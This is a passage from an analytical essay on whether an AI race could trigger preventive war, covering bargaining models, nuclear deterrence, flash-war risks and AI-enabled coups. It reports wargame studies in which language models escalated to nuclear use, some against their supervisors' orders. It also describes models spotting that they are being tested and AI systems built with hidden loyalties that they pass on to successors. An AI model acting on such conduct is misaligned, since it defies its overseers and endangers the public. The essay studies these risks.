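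Both sides do worse by fighting, since war leaves each with 4 on average and an even split would give each 5. The rising state would gladly promise an even split, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep that promise, and nobody could force it to.

If the falling state's chance of winning drops only to 45%, it prefers waiting to fighting now. Fighting next period would be worth 3.5, so the best peaceful offer now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. The break-even point is about 43%. The state's chance could even fall to 10% without a war if it dropped five percentage points in each of eight periods, because waiting would be better than fighting at every step. The speed of the change therefore matters more than the final distribution of power.

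A government watching a rival's AI project wouldn't know whether its own position was about to collapse. The table shows how much risk that government would accept if its chance of winning could either stay at 50% or drop to 10%.

| Cost of war to each side, per period | Value of fighting now | Highest chance of the drop it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 44% |
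| 0.4 | 1 | 100% |

If war destroys four-fifths of what the two states are fighting over (a loss of 0.4 for each), the declining state has nothing to gain from attacking, even if its decline is certain. A full nuclear war would be at least that destructive. So by this calculation, a nuclear power has reason to attack another only if it believes it can keep the war limited.

A state about to lose its lead faces the same problem. If its chance of winning would fall from 90% to 50%, attacking is worth 8 and waiting 4.6, a difference of 3.4. The difference was 3 for the state whose chance would fall from 50% to 10%. The model therefore does not imply that the weaker side will always be the one to attack.

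### How likely is an attack over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that the absolute probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the same study, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which can include strikes too small to count as wars.

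Their framework, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up.

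The finding about monopolies is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the state that is behind makes most of the threats. But the arithmetic suggests that the leader has more to lose from a rival's success, and the leader might also have better weapons for an attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, already recommends an exercise in which American officials would work out at what point, and by what means, they might try to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

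Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that CNAS author Jacob Stokes had raised the possibility of striking Chinese data centres. Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. A recommendation to hold an exercise is very different from a plan to attack, but it does mean that a government could come to treat such an attack as an ordinary policy option before any crisis.

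In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants playing American officials learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and wanted government support. The participants who believed in a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response. That fits Burdette and Demelash's framework, though people take risks in an exercise that they might not take in office.

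Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* starts from the same paper by Fearon but reaches a gloomier view. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. No treaty could bind it after that, because other states would have no way to punish it. He points out that other countries might welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, but without that guarantee, a country that waits has to rely on its rival's goodwill.

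One reader replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%, because nuclear forces are hard to neutralise. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that arrive too gradually to provoke anyone. The disagreement matters a great deal in the model above, where a 50% chance of a sudden collapse would justify an attack even if war cost each side 0.3 per period, while a 10% chance would not justify one at a cost of 0.1. James Fearon also doubts, in his chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that would protect a nuclear deterrent.

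Neither Burdette and Demelash, who call the risk "low", nor Delaney, who is pessimistic, gives a figure for catastrophic war. Delaney's estimates for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction imply a 17% chance that China attacks American AI and the United States refuses to back down. If a third of those confrontations led to catastrophe, the attempt to create a single regime would carry a catastrophic risk of nearly 6%. The opening example assumed a yearly risk of 0.05% under one regime and 0.3% under rivalry. At those rates, the regime would need to last about 23 years to offset the risk of creating it.

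### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and argues that they count against racing. If they are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have good reason to attack it before it succeeded.

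The United States could avoid this danger in any of three cases, but Katzke and Futerman think each one undermines the case for racing. China might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but this seems unlikely because it would need so much energy, equipment and staff. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be very close and the United States would have no spare time to make its AI safe.

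The sprint achieves little if Chinese spies can steal the research and China keeps up. But if security is good enough to stop them, China may decide that only force will work. That security would probably also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it doesn't show that an attack is likely in practice. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has less reason to race and less reason to fear an attack. The problem arises when the leader and a rival both believe in that advantage, because their belief could start a war even if it is mistaken.

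### What might hold governments back

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons both for and against expecting the attempt to start a war. One reason for restraint is that superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. According to CNAS, AGI has become a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't dominate thinking there as it does in Silicon Valley.

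Doubt about AI's power can't be relied on to prevent an attack, because it would disappear just when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it could see its rival's leading AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Donald Trump already says that whoever wins in AI wins outright. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI might become would be better prepared for it but might also be more willing to attack.

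Poor intelligence can prevent an attack or cause one. Better algorithms are hard to detect from outside, as Arnold pointed out, so a government might miss a rival's breakthrough and never consider attacking. It might also attack because it wrongly believes a rival has made a breakthrough. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

Rendall and colleagues add that this uncertainty could lead both sides to enter a crisis expecting to win. For example, one side might not know that its rival had already broken into its military networks. A private company could also cause alarm without its government's involvement. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

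Fear of nuclear war is a stronger restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles near its coast. That precedent is less alarming than it first appears, because Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

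An attacker might also hope to stay below the nuclear threshold. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China could consider a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike less dangerous than letting an American project succeed. They cite a war game about AI in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Such escalation is easier to picture because of Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Delaney notes that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI facilities would seem much less extraordinary.

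Governments may also doubt that an attack would achieve anything lasting. Organski and Kugler found that the losers of the world wars took only about 15 to 20 years to regain the power they would have had without the war. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. An attack on data centres would destroy chips but leave the researchers' knowledge mostly intact, and it would give the victim a strong reason to hide its next project.

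A state that has fallen behind might also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary. Patell and Guest argue that such a state would need reassurance only until it caught up or found an advantage elsewhere. The leader can encourage it to wait by making the lead look smaller or less permanent, and can discourage it from waiting by boasting about lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as language that gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

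Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are fully racing to build superintelligence. China hasn't publicly acted as if it were trying to get there first, and by the time they wrote, Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that benefit from it. If Beijing came to believe that talk, it might feel forced to start racing.

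### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test began in August 1945, when the United States became the only country with atomic bombs. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. They had a monopoly they expected to lose, which Burdette and Demelash consider the most dangerous position.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to stop other countries from building the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances build atomic weapons, and would destroy any attempt before it got far. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, and several American air force officers made similar arguments. But the government never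 adopted a policy of preventive war. A major policy review, NSC-68, rejected it in April 1950, and Truman publicly called it a weapon of dictators that September.

Moral objections helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union, but so did doubts that an attack would succeed. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of the country's industrial capacity but would not force it to surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

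Bad intelligence also helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union. The CIA thought the Soviets would most probably test their first bomb in mid-1953. They tested it in August 1949, so American leaders lost their monopoly while they still believed they had years to decide. If American leaders had known the true date, the advocates of preventive war would have had a more urgent case, but the military obstacles would have been just as large.

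Stalin's behaviour is a better guide to how a country might respond to falling behind. When the United States, a hostile rival, was the only country with the atomic bomb, he didn't attack. He ordered a crash programme to build one, relied on spies inside the American project and kept a large army in the middle of Europe. Delaney's argument suggests he should have been more willing to fight. But Stalin had good reason to think he could catch up before the American arsenal became overwhelming, and a superintelligence that improved itself within months might not leave a rival that much time.

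This case turned out well mainly because leaders expected a preventive war to bring heavy losses and probably fail. If AI had given them a reliable way to disable a rival's programme with few losses of their own, they might have chosen differently. Governments have been much more willing to attack nuclear programmes in countries that couldn't retaliate in kind, including Iraq, Syria and Iran.

### The Soviet collapse

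Copeland's theory explains the end of the Cold War less well. The Soviet economy fell steadily further behind the American one in the 1980s, and in 1989 the Soviet Union lost its allies in eastern Europe. It still had several hundred thousand soldiers in the region and more than 30,000 nuclear warheads. Yet its leaders didn't start a war to preserve the country's position, and it had broken up by the end of 1991.

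The calculation above gives a plausible reason why the Soviet Union did not attack as it declined. A war with the United States would have destroyed nearly everything Soviet leaders were trying to keep, so even a steep decline was better than fighting. They could also accept being weaker because their nuclear weapons still protected them from invasion. And an attack would not have solved their problem, since much of the decline came from their own economy.

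The events of 1991 are an imperfect model for an AI transition, though supporters of a dominant coalition, including Amodei, have sometimes used them as one. The United States became the only superpower because the Soviet Union fell apart, which hardly anyone expected even a few years earlier. Soviet leaders never had to decide whether to stop a visible American project that might soon disarm them. A rival watching an AI sprint would face that decision, and it could attack the project itself.

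The Soviet collapse was also less peaceful than it looked at first. Wars broke out in Chechnya, Tajikistan and the Caucasus, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. None of these has been a catastrophic conflict so far, but a state that accepts its decline can still fight to reverse it later.

### Slowing the shift or sharing it

If sudden shifts in power are the main danger, the risk of war may depend on how a single regime is created. A state that moved rapidly toward dominance would give its rivals the strongest reason to attack. A jointly governed regime would threaten them much less if it roughly preserved the balance of power among its members. Negotiating it would still carry some risk, because inspections might reveal weaknesses and one side might use the talks to gain time.

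A leading state could also slow its own rise. In the model, the same decline from 50% to 10% was peaceful when it took eight periods instead of one. Limits on the pace of AI development might therefore help to prevent war even if they didn't change who came out ahead. But the rival would have to be able to check that the limits were being followed, because otherwise it couldn't tell a slow rise from a secretly fast one.

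Offers to share the benefits of AI later are less useful than they sound. The rising state in the model could not prevent war by promising future income, because the falling state knew it would soon be too weak to enforce the promise. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's 2024 plans have this weakness, since other countries would receive most of the benefits after the coalition had won. Sharing chips or models before then would be more convincing because it would strengthen the rival, but a state seeking dominance would not want that.

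Delaney thinks credible promises are probably the most important way to reduce the risk, and suggests two ways AI might help. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders intended to keep a treaty. A superintelligence could also refuse to help its own country overpower others. Both ideas work only if the rival trusts the technology, and the rival's experts would need a chance to examine it before the leading country had won.

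Whether states could agree not to try for dominance depends on how much they value winning. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, and a race between them is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

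That result depends heavily on the low value Katzke and Futerman give to racing alone. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do best by racing, whatever its rival did, and both would end up worse off than if they had held back. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner would still have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and stop the people who ran it from seizing power at home. A government that thinks it can manage all three will value winning more highly and be harder to persuade to hold back.

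## Could AI-armed rival blocs keep a stable balance?

Even if the leading powers agreed not to seek dominance, they would still be rivals and would still be improving their AI. To keep a stable balance, they would have to get through each advance without one bloc overpowering another, and each crisis without a major war.

### Could one bloc win before its rival was ready?

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between AI systems that seek power, and ask whether one of them would end up in control. The model also gives a rough picture of two states that use AI to develop weapons. The leader reaches a certain level of AI first and starts preparing an attack that would permanently disempower its rival. The rival reaches the same level later, and only then starts preparing a defence. The leader wins if its attack is ready first, which happens when:

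attack time < lag + defence time

The two cases below use numbers from the paper, taking the unit as days.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Attack ready | Defence ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, fast attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | One winner |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | Both survive |

When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for uncertainty of a few days in these numbers, the leader still wins almost every time in the first case but only about 0.3% of the time in the second.

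The rule favours the attacker, because a defender that works just as fast still loses if it starts later. To survive, the rival needs a lag shorter than the attack time minus the defence time. The limit is three days in the first case and 27 in the second.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacking will often be quicker than defending, at least in cyberspace. If a network has 100 flaws and each side has time to find only one, the defender has a 99% chance of fixing a different flaw from the one the attacker found. The advantage can shift to the defender when both sides invest heavily, because the defender may then fix nearly all the flaws.

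The model fits states less well than AI systems. It assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, whereas a government would worry about what happens if the attack fails. It also assumes that the rival starts with no defence, whereas a nuclear power already has one, so the leader would need an attack that made nuclear weapons useless.

But the balance has to survive many such races. If each new generation of AI gave the leader a 3% chance of winning outright, the balance would have only a 54% chance of lasting through 20 generations.

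### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Chinese models appear to be a few months behind American ones. Wildeford and Delaney estimated the gap at about six months in 2025, and it may have changed since. Outsiders can't test models that companies haven't released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than it looks.

A lag of a few months would be dangerous if a decisive attack took only a few weeks to prepare, as a cyberattack might. It would matter much less if the attack required new weapons that took years to build.

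A gap in benchmark scores can also misrepresent a gap in military power. Benchmarks measure how well a model does a set of tasks, but a state with more chips can run more copies of its model. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much computing power as China in 2025, so the scores may understate its advantage. But China builds far more ships and small drones, which matters because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be manufactured before it is of any use.

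Fearon stresses this delay in his chapter in the Perry World House and RAND volume. A new weapon needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who often disagree. He suggests that the biggest military advantage may go to the state that best uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, which probably depends more on its government than on its AI.

Opponents can use the delay to respond. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) points to the war in Ukraine, where each side countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and even simple netting. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its machines. How fast it could replace them would limit what it could do, however capable its software was.

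Weisiger also doubts that superior intelligence can guarantee victory against a competent opponent. French and British generals could have cut off the German advance in 1940 if they had understood the plan sooner, even though the plan looks brilliant in hindsight. AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail. An early military AI would probably also have blind spots that its enemies could exploit.

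### Could AI defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

A state with secure nuclear weapons can fall behind in AI and still refuse to submit. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways some analysts think AI could change that. It might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them all at once, or it might make missile defence good enough to stop every warhead.

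Fearon thinks both are unlikely. To disarm a rival with a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random, and AI cannot predict a route that a commander chooses by tossing a coin in private.

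Suppose a state has 100 hidden weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 100, it would need a 99.99% chance against each weapon.

The chances might not be independent, though, because a cyberattack on the command system could disable all 100 weapons together. Having so many would then be no protection. Fearon replies that such damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before their crews regained contact. States can also isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and give crews printed codes.

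He considers perfect missile defence even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could avoid missile defences altogether by smuggling a small nuclear weapon into its rival's territory or releasing one from an unmanned submarine near a port. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large lakes.

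Fearon's argument is strongest against an attack that depends on hardware. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces, though he considers such highly effective mind control fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that being hard to imagine doesn't make a threat improbable. They also quote a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

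A rival might also fail to build countermeasures in time, because they take years to build too and it might not know that it needed them. But the attacker has to find nearly every weapon, because the defender needs only a few to survive. This gives a defender with a big and varied arsenal a large advantage. A state with a few dozen missiles at known bases would be much more vulnerable.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that the AI race is less attractive than its supporters suggest, whether or not AI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence remains intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if AI undermines it, international security is in grave danger whoever wins.

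AI might also weaken deterrence without ending it. Governments that feared being disarmed might keep bombers in the air, hide bombs abroad or build missiles that accept no orders after launch. Fearon thinks such measures could preserve the threat of retaliation, but he accepts that some would be dangerous. For example, a missile that can't receive orders is protected from false ones, but it also can't be recalled. Rival blocs might therefore become harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by accident.

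Nuclear weapons also protect some things better than others. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about what is at stake can win even if its army is weaker. A nuclear threat is therefore more believable from a government facing invasion than from one defending a distant partner. AI that helped China disable American forces in the western Pacific could greatly affect a war over Taiwan, even if it didn't threaten the American nuclear deterrent.

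### How a crisis could get out of hand

If neither bloc can safely attack the other, the main danger is a war that neither planned. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the Perry World House and RAND volume about a possible "flash war". The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send prices plunging within minutes. In a flash war, one side's automated systems would respond to what looked like an attack, the other side's would respond to that, and both could do great damage before anyone understood what was happening. A hotline between leaders might be too slow to help.

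Seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But these promises don't cover a clash between drones, and a leader with a few minutes to decide may rely on whatever an AI system recommends. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had reason to doubt his computer's warning of a US missile attack, but an officer whose system had been right thousands of times might have no reason to doubt it.

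Promises may also weaken as states fall behind. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. The more a state feared a disarming strike, the less time it would want to leave for human judgement, so such automation could become attractive again.

Uncertainty about relative strength would make bargaining harder. As Fearon and Powell argue, two states can fail to reach a settlement if both are too confident of winning. Governments can count a rival's missile silos from space, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way, and that tests of its abilities are often misleading. One bloc might think its better models would decide a war while the other expected its factories to, and neither could be sure it was right without fighting.

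Uncertainty can sometimes restrain both sides. Fearon suggests that if each bloc fears the other has broken into its networks, neither can trust its own forces to work when needed. That would make starting a complicated attack less tempting. But the effect depends on both sides having the same doubts. A bloc that believed its own systems were secure would be much less restrained.

Crises may also begin in smaller wars. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) break this danger into four factors: how often smaller wars happen, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often they fail to de-escalate. Multiplying the four gives the expected rate of wars between great powers.

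Suppose, for illustration, that there are 60 smaller wars a year, that great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, that a dangerous confrontation follows in 5% of those, and that diplomacy fails in 2% of confrontations. That gives 0.006 great-power wars a year, or about one every 167 years. If diplomacy failed 4% of the time, the rate would double. AI could therefore make smaller wars much more dangerous without making them more common, by leaving diplomats less time to resolve confrontations.

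The Cold War record makes it unlikely that proxy wars had a very high risk of escalating, but it can't show that the risk was small. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars, and by Kempkey and colleagues' count none became a direct war between them. If there were 50 such wars and each had a 6% chance of escalating, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did.

Evidence also suggests that the calm took constant work. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Kempkey and colleagues credit the lack of a superpower war to channels of communication built up over decades, having hours rather than seconds to decide, some distance between the superpowers and the forces they backed, and a shared sense of which actions might lead to nuclear war. They doubt that all of these would survive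 in a war fought with AI.

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and both governments found it convenient to keep quiet. Constant surveillance and automated analysis would make a secret like that much harder to keep, and a government that might otherwise have ignored an incident could face public pressure to respond.

Smaller wars can also make direct war between great powers less likely by giving them another way to compete. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 without coming into direct confrontation with NATO, and the danger rose sharply when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Cheap autonomous weapons might let great powers compete through proxies while risking few of their own people. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to increase the risk overall, but they are less confident about how much and say the increase may be small.

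### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play the part of governments. In an influential early experiment by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, models ran invented countries and could take actions such as negotiating trade deals, sending messages, launching cyberattacks or using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model tended to escalate at first, although peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear attacks were rare. The same paper describes 2025 tests of 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

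The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

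| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through a simulated accident, though it had already chosen extreme actions in those games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

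GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Even so, testing a model only without deadlines may miss how it would behave in a real crisis, which would probably have them.

The results of two other studies from 2026 are less alarming. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to choose from a short list of responses, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, and chose actual use less than 2% of the time. They chose threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31%) than when advising the United States (10%). This gap may partly reflect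 real differences in strategy rather than bias.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of business students in four exercises, including one about Taiwan. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, but both they and the students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The second-round rate was close to chance, since each decision offered three to six options and random choices would have matched about 17% to 33% of the time.

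The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference between their results. Payne's models had an opponent to beat over many turns, and in several scenarios Payne told them that backing down would be disastrous. Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions, with no opponent and no later turns. The sample sizes also differ greatly. Each of Payne's models played 14 times, counting games against itself twice, so the gap between 86% and 64% is three games (12 versus nine).

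None of these experiments can show how likely a real war is. The models faced no consequences, and models can often detect that they are being tested. In real governments, officials argue with each other and can ask for more time. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the students in the other study had never run a country. Newer models released since then may behave differently.

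The experiments are better evidence about reliability. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A leader might ask only once, so an adviser this inconsistent would be dangerous even if its average recommendation was sensible.

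The results also suggest that a bloc will struggle to reassure its rivals if it can't be sure how its own system will behave under pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### How AI could make the balance safer

AI could also remove some of the causes of past crises. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control agreements, and that it might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge one another. Better analysis could reduce false alarms. If AI had screened out 90% of the American false alarms between 1977 and 1984, officers would have dealt with about 14 a year instead of 144. But each remaining alarm might have been more dangerous, because officers would have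 had more reason to believe it.

More accurate estimates of strength would help states bargain, and two governments with similar data and good models might reach similar estimates. But AI would probably be better at assessing tanks and missiles than the other side's AI systems, which may matter more in a future war.

A system that tracks mobile missile launchers could be used to check that a rival was keeping to an agreed limit or to choose targets. Blocs might therefore be safer if they could count each other's weapons without knowing exactly where they were. For example, inspectors could count launchers at factories and bases before they disperse. Spy satellites with very good AI would make that compromise harder to maintain, because they could find the launchers afterward.

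Credible commitments could be the greatest benefit, since the lack of them is one of the main reasons rational states fight. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might let countries make promises they couldn't break. For example, two blocs could bind their automated forces to stay out of an agreed zone. That would depend on verification, which is difficult for the reasons already discussed.

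However, a state that can make an unbreakable promise can also make an unbreakable threat. A bloc might program its forces to attack automatically if its rival crossed a certain line, hoping to force the rival to give way. If both blocs did this over the same territory, neither could back down. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems are behind them, because people have less control. Commitments would make the balance safer only if states used them mainly to restrain themselves.

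### Would three or more blocs be different?

A third bloc would make it harder for anyone to win outright. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leader is likely to have a shorter head start when more groups are developing advanced AI. The leader would also have to defeat more than one rival. If it had an independent 20% chance of defeating each of two rivals, it would have only a 4% chance of defeating both. If the same software flaw left both rivals defenceless, the chance could be as high as 20%. An attack on one rival would also warn the other, unless the leader attacked both at once.

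A third bloc could make accidental war more likely. If someone disables a bloc's satellite, the victim might blame the wrong rival, a mistake it would be less likely to make with only one major rival to suspect. The third bloc might even try to start a war between the other two. Faster weapons would make this worse by leaving less time to find out who was responsible.

Arms control would be harder as well. Two rivals can agree to equal arsenals of 1,000 warheads each. If a third also has 1,000, each faces 2,000 from the other two. If each insists on having as many as its rivals combined, no set of numbers will satisfy all three. Fearon's argument implies that they don't need to match that total, because a state only needs enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, whatever its rivals have, but governments have often wanted more.

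A third bloc might also be much weaker in AI than the other two while still having a large nuclear arsenal, as Russia does now. It would then have the most reason to fear a surprise attack and to automate its response. Adding blocs would probably make world domination less likely but an unintended war more likely. The extra protection against domination might be worth that risk if AI could overcome secure nuclear forces, but if those forces already prevent domination, a third bloc would add danger for little benefit.

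## Could a lone AI-backed enforcer be relied on?

Having several blocs makes it harder for any one to dominate, but that protection justifies the dangers of rivalry only if a lone enforcer would be dangerous too. The people in charge of a lone enforcer might abuse its power, or its AI might stop obeying anyone, and either failure could be permanent.

### Machines that follow every order

In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army jailed him, other officers led his troops into the city, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

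Refusal is a better safeguard when a ruler needs many people. Suppose an abusive order needs 20 senior officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If the order needs only two officers, it is 19%. As Xu's case shows, a refusal also achieves little if someone else can do the job, and AI systems might always be able to replace whoever refuses.

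Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could end that need. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. A developer could also build a hidden loyalty into a system that seemed to obey the law, and if AI systems designed their successors, they could pass that loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the AI that was best at hacking, planning or designing weapons for themselves. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because some past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions while the rest of the armed forces stayed out.

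An enforcement regime would be especially tempting to seize, because it could already watch and defeat everyone else's forces. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, while supporters of dominance by a democracy usually worry about foreign ones. If a dictator did take power in the United States, other countries would depend on American courts and voters to remove him.

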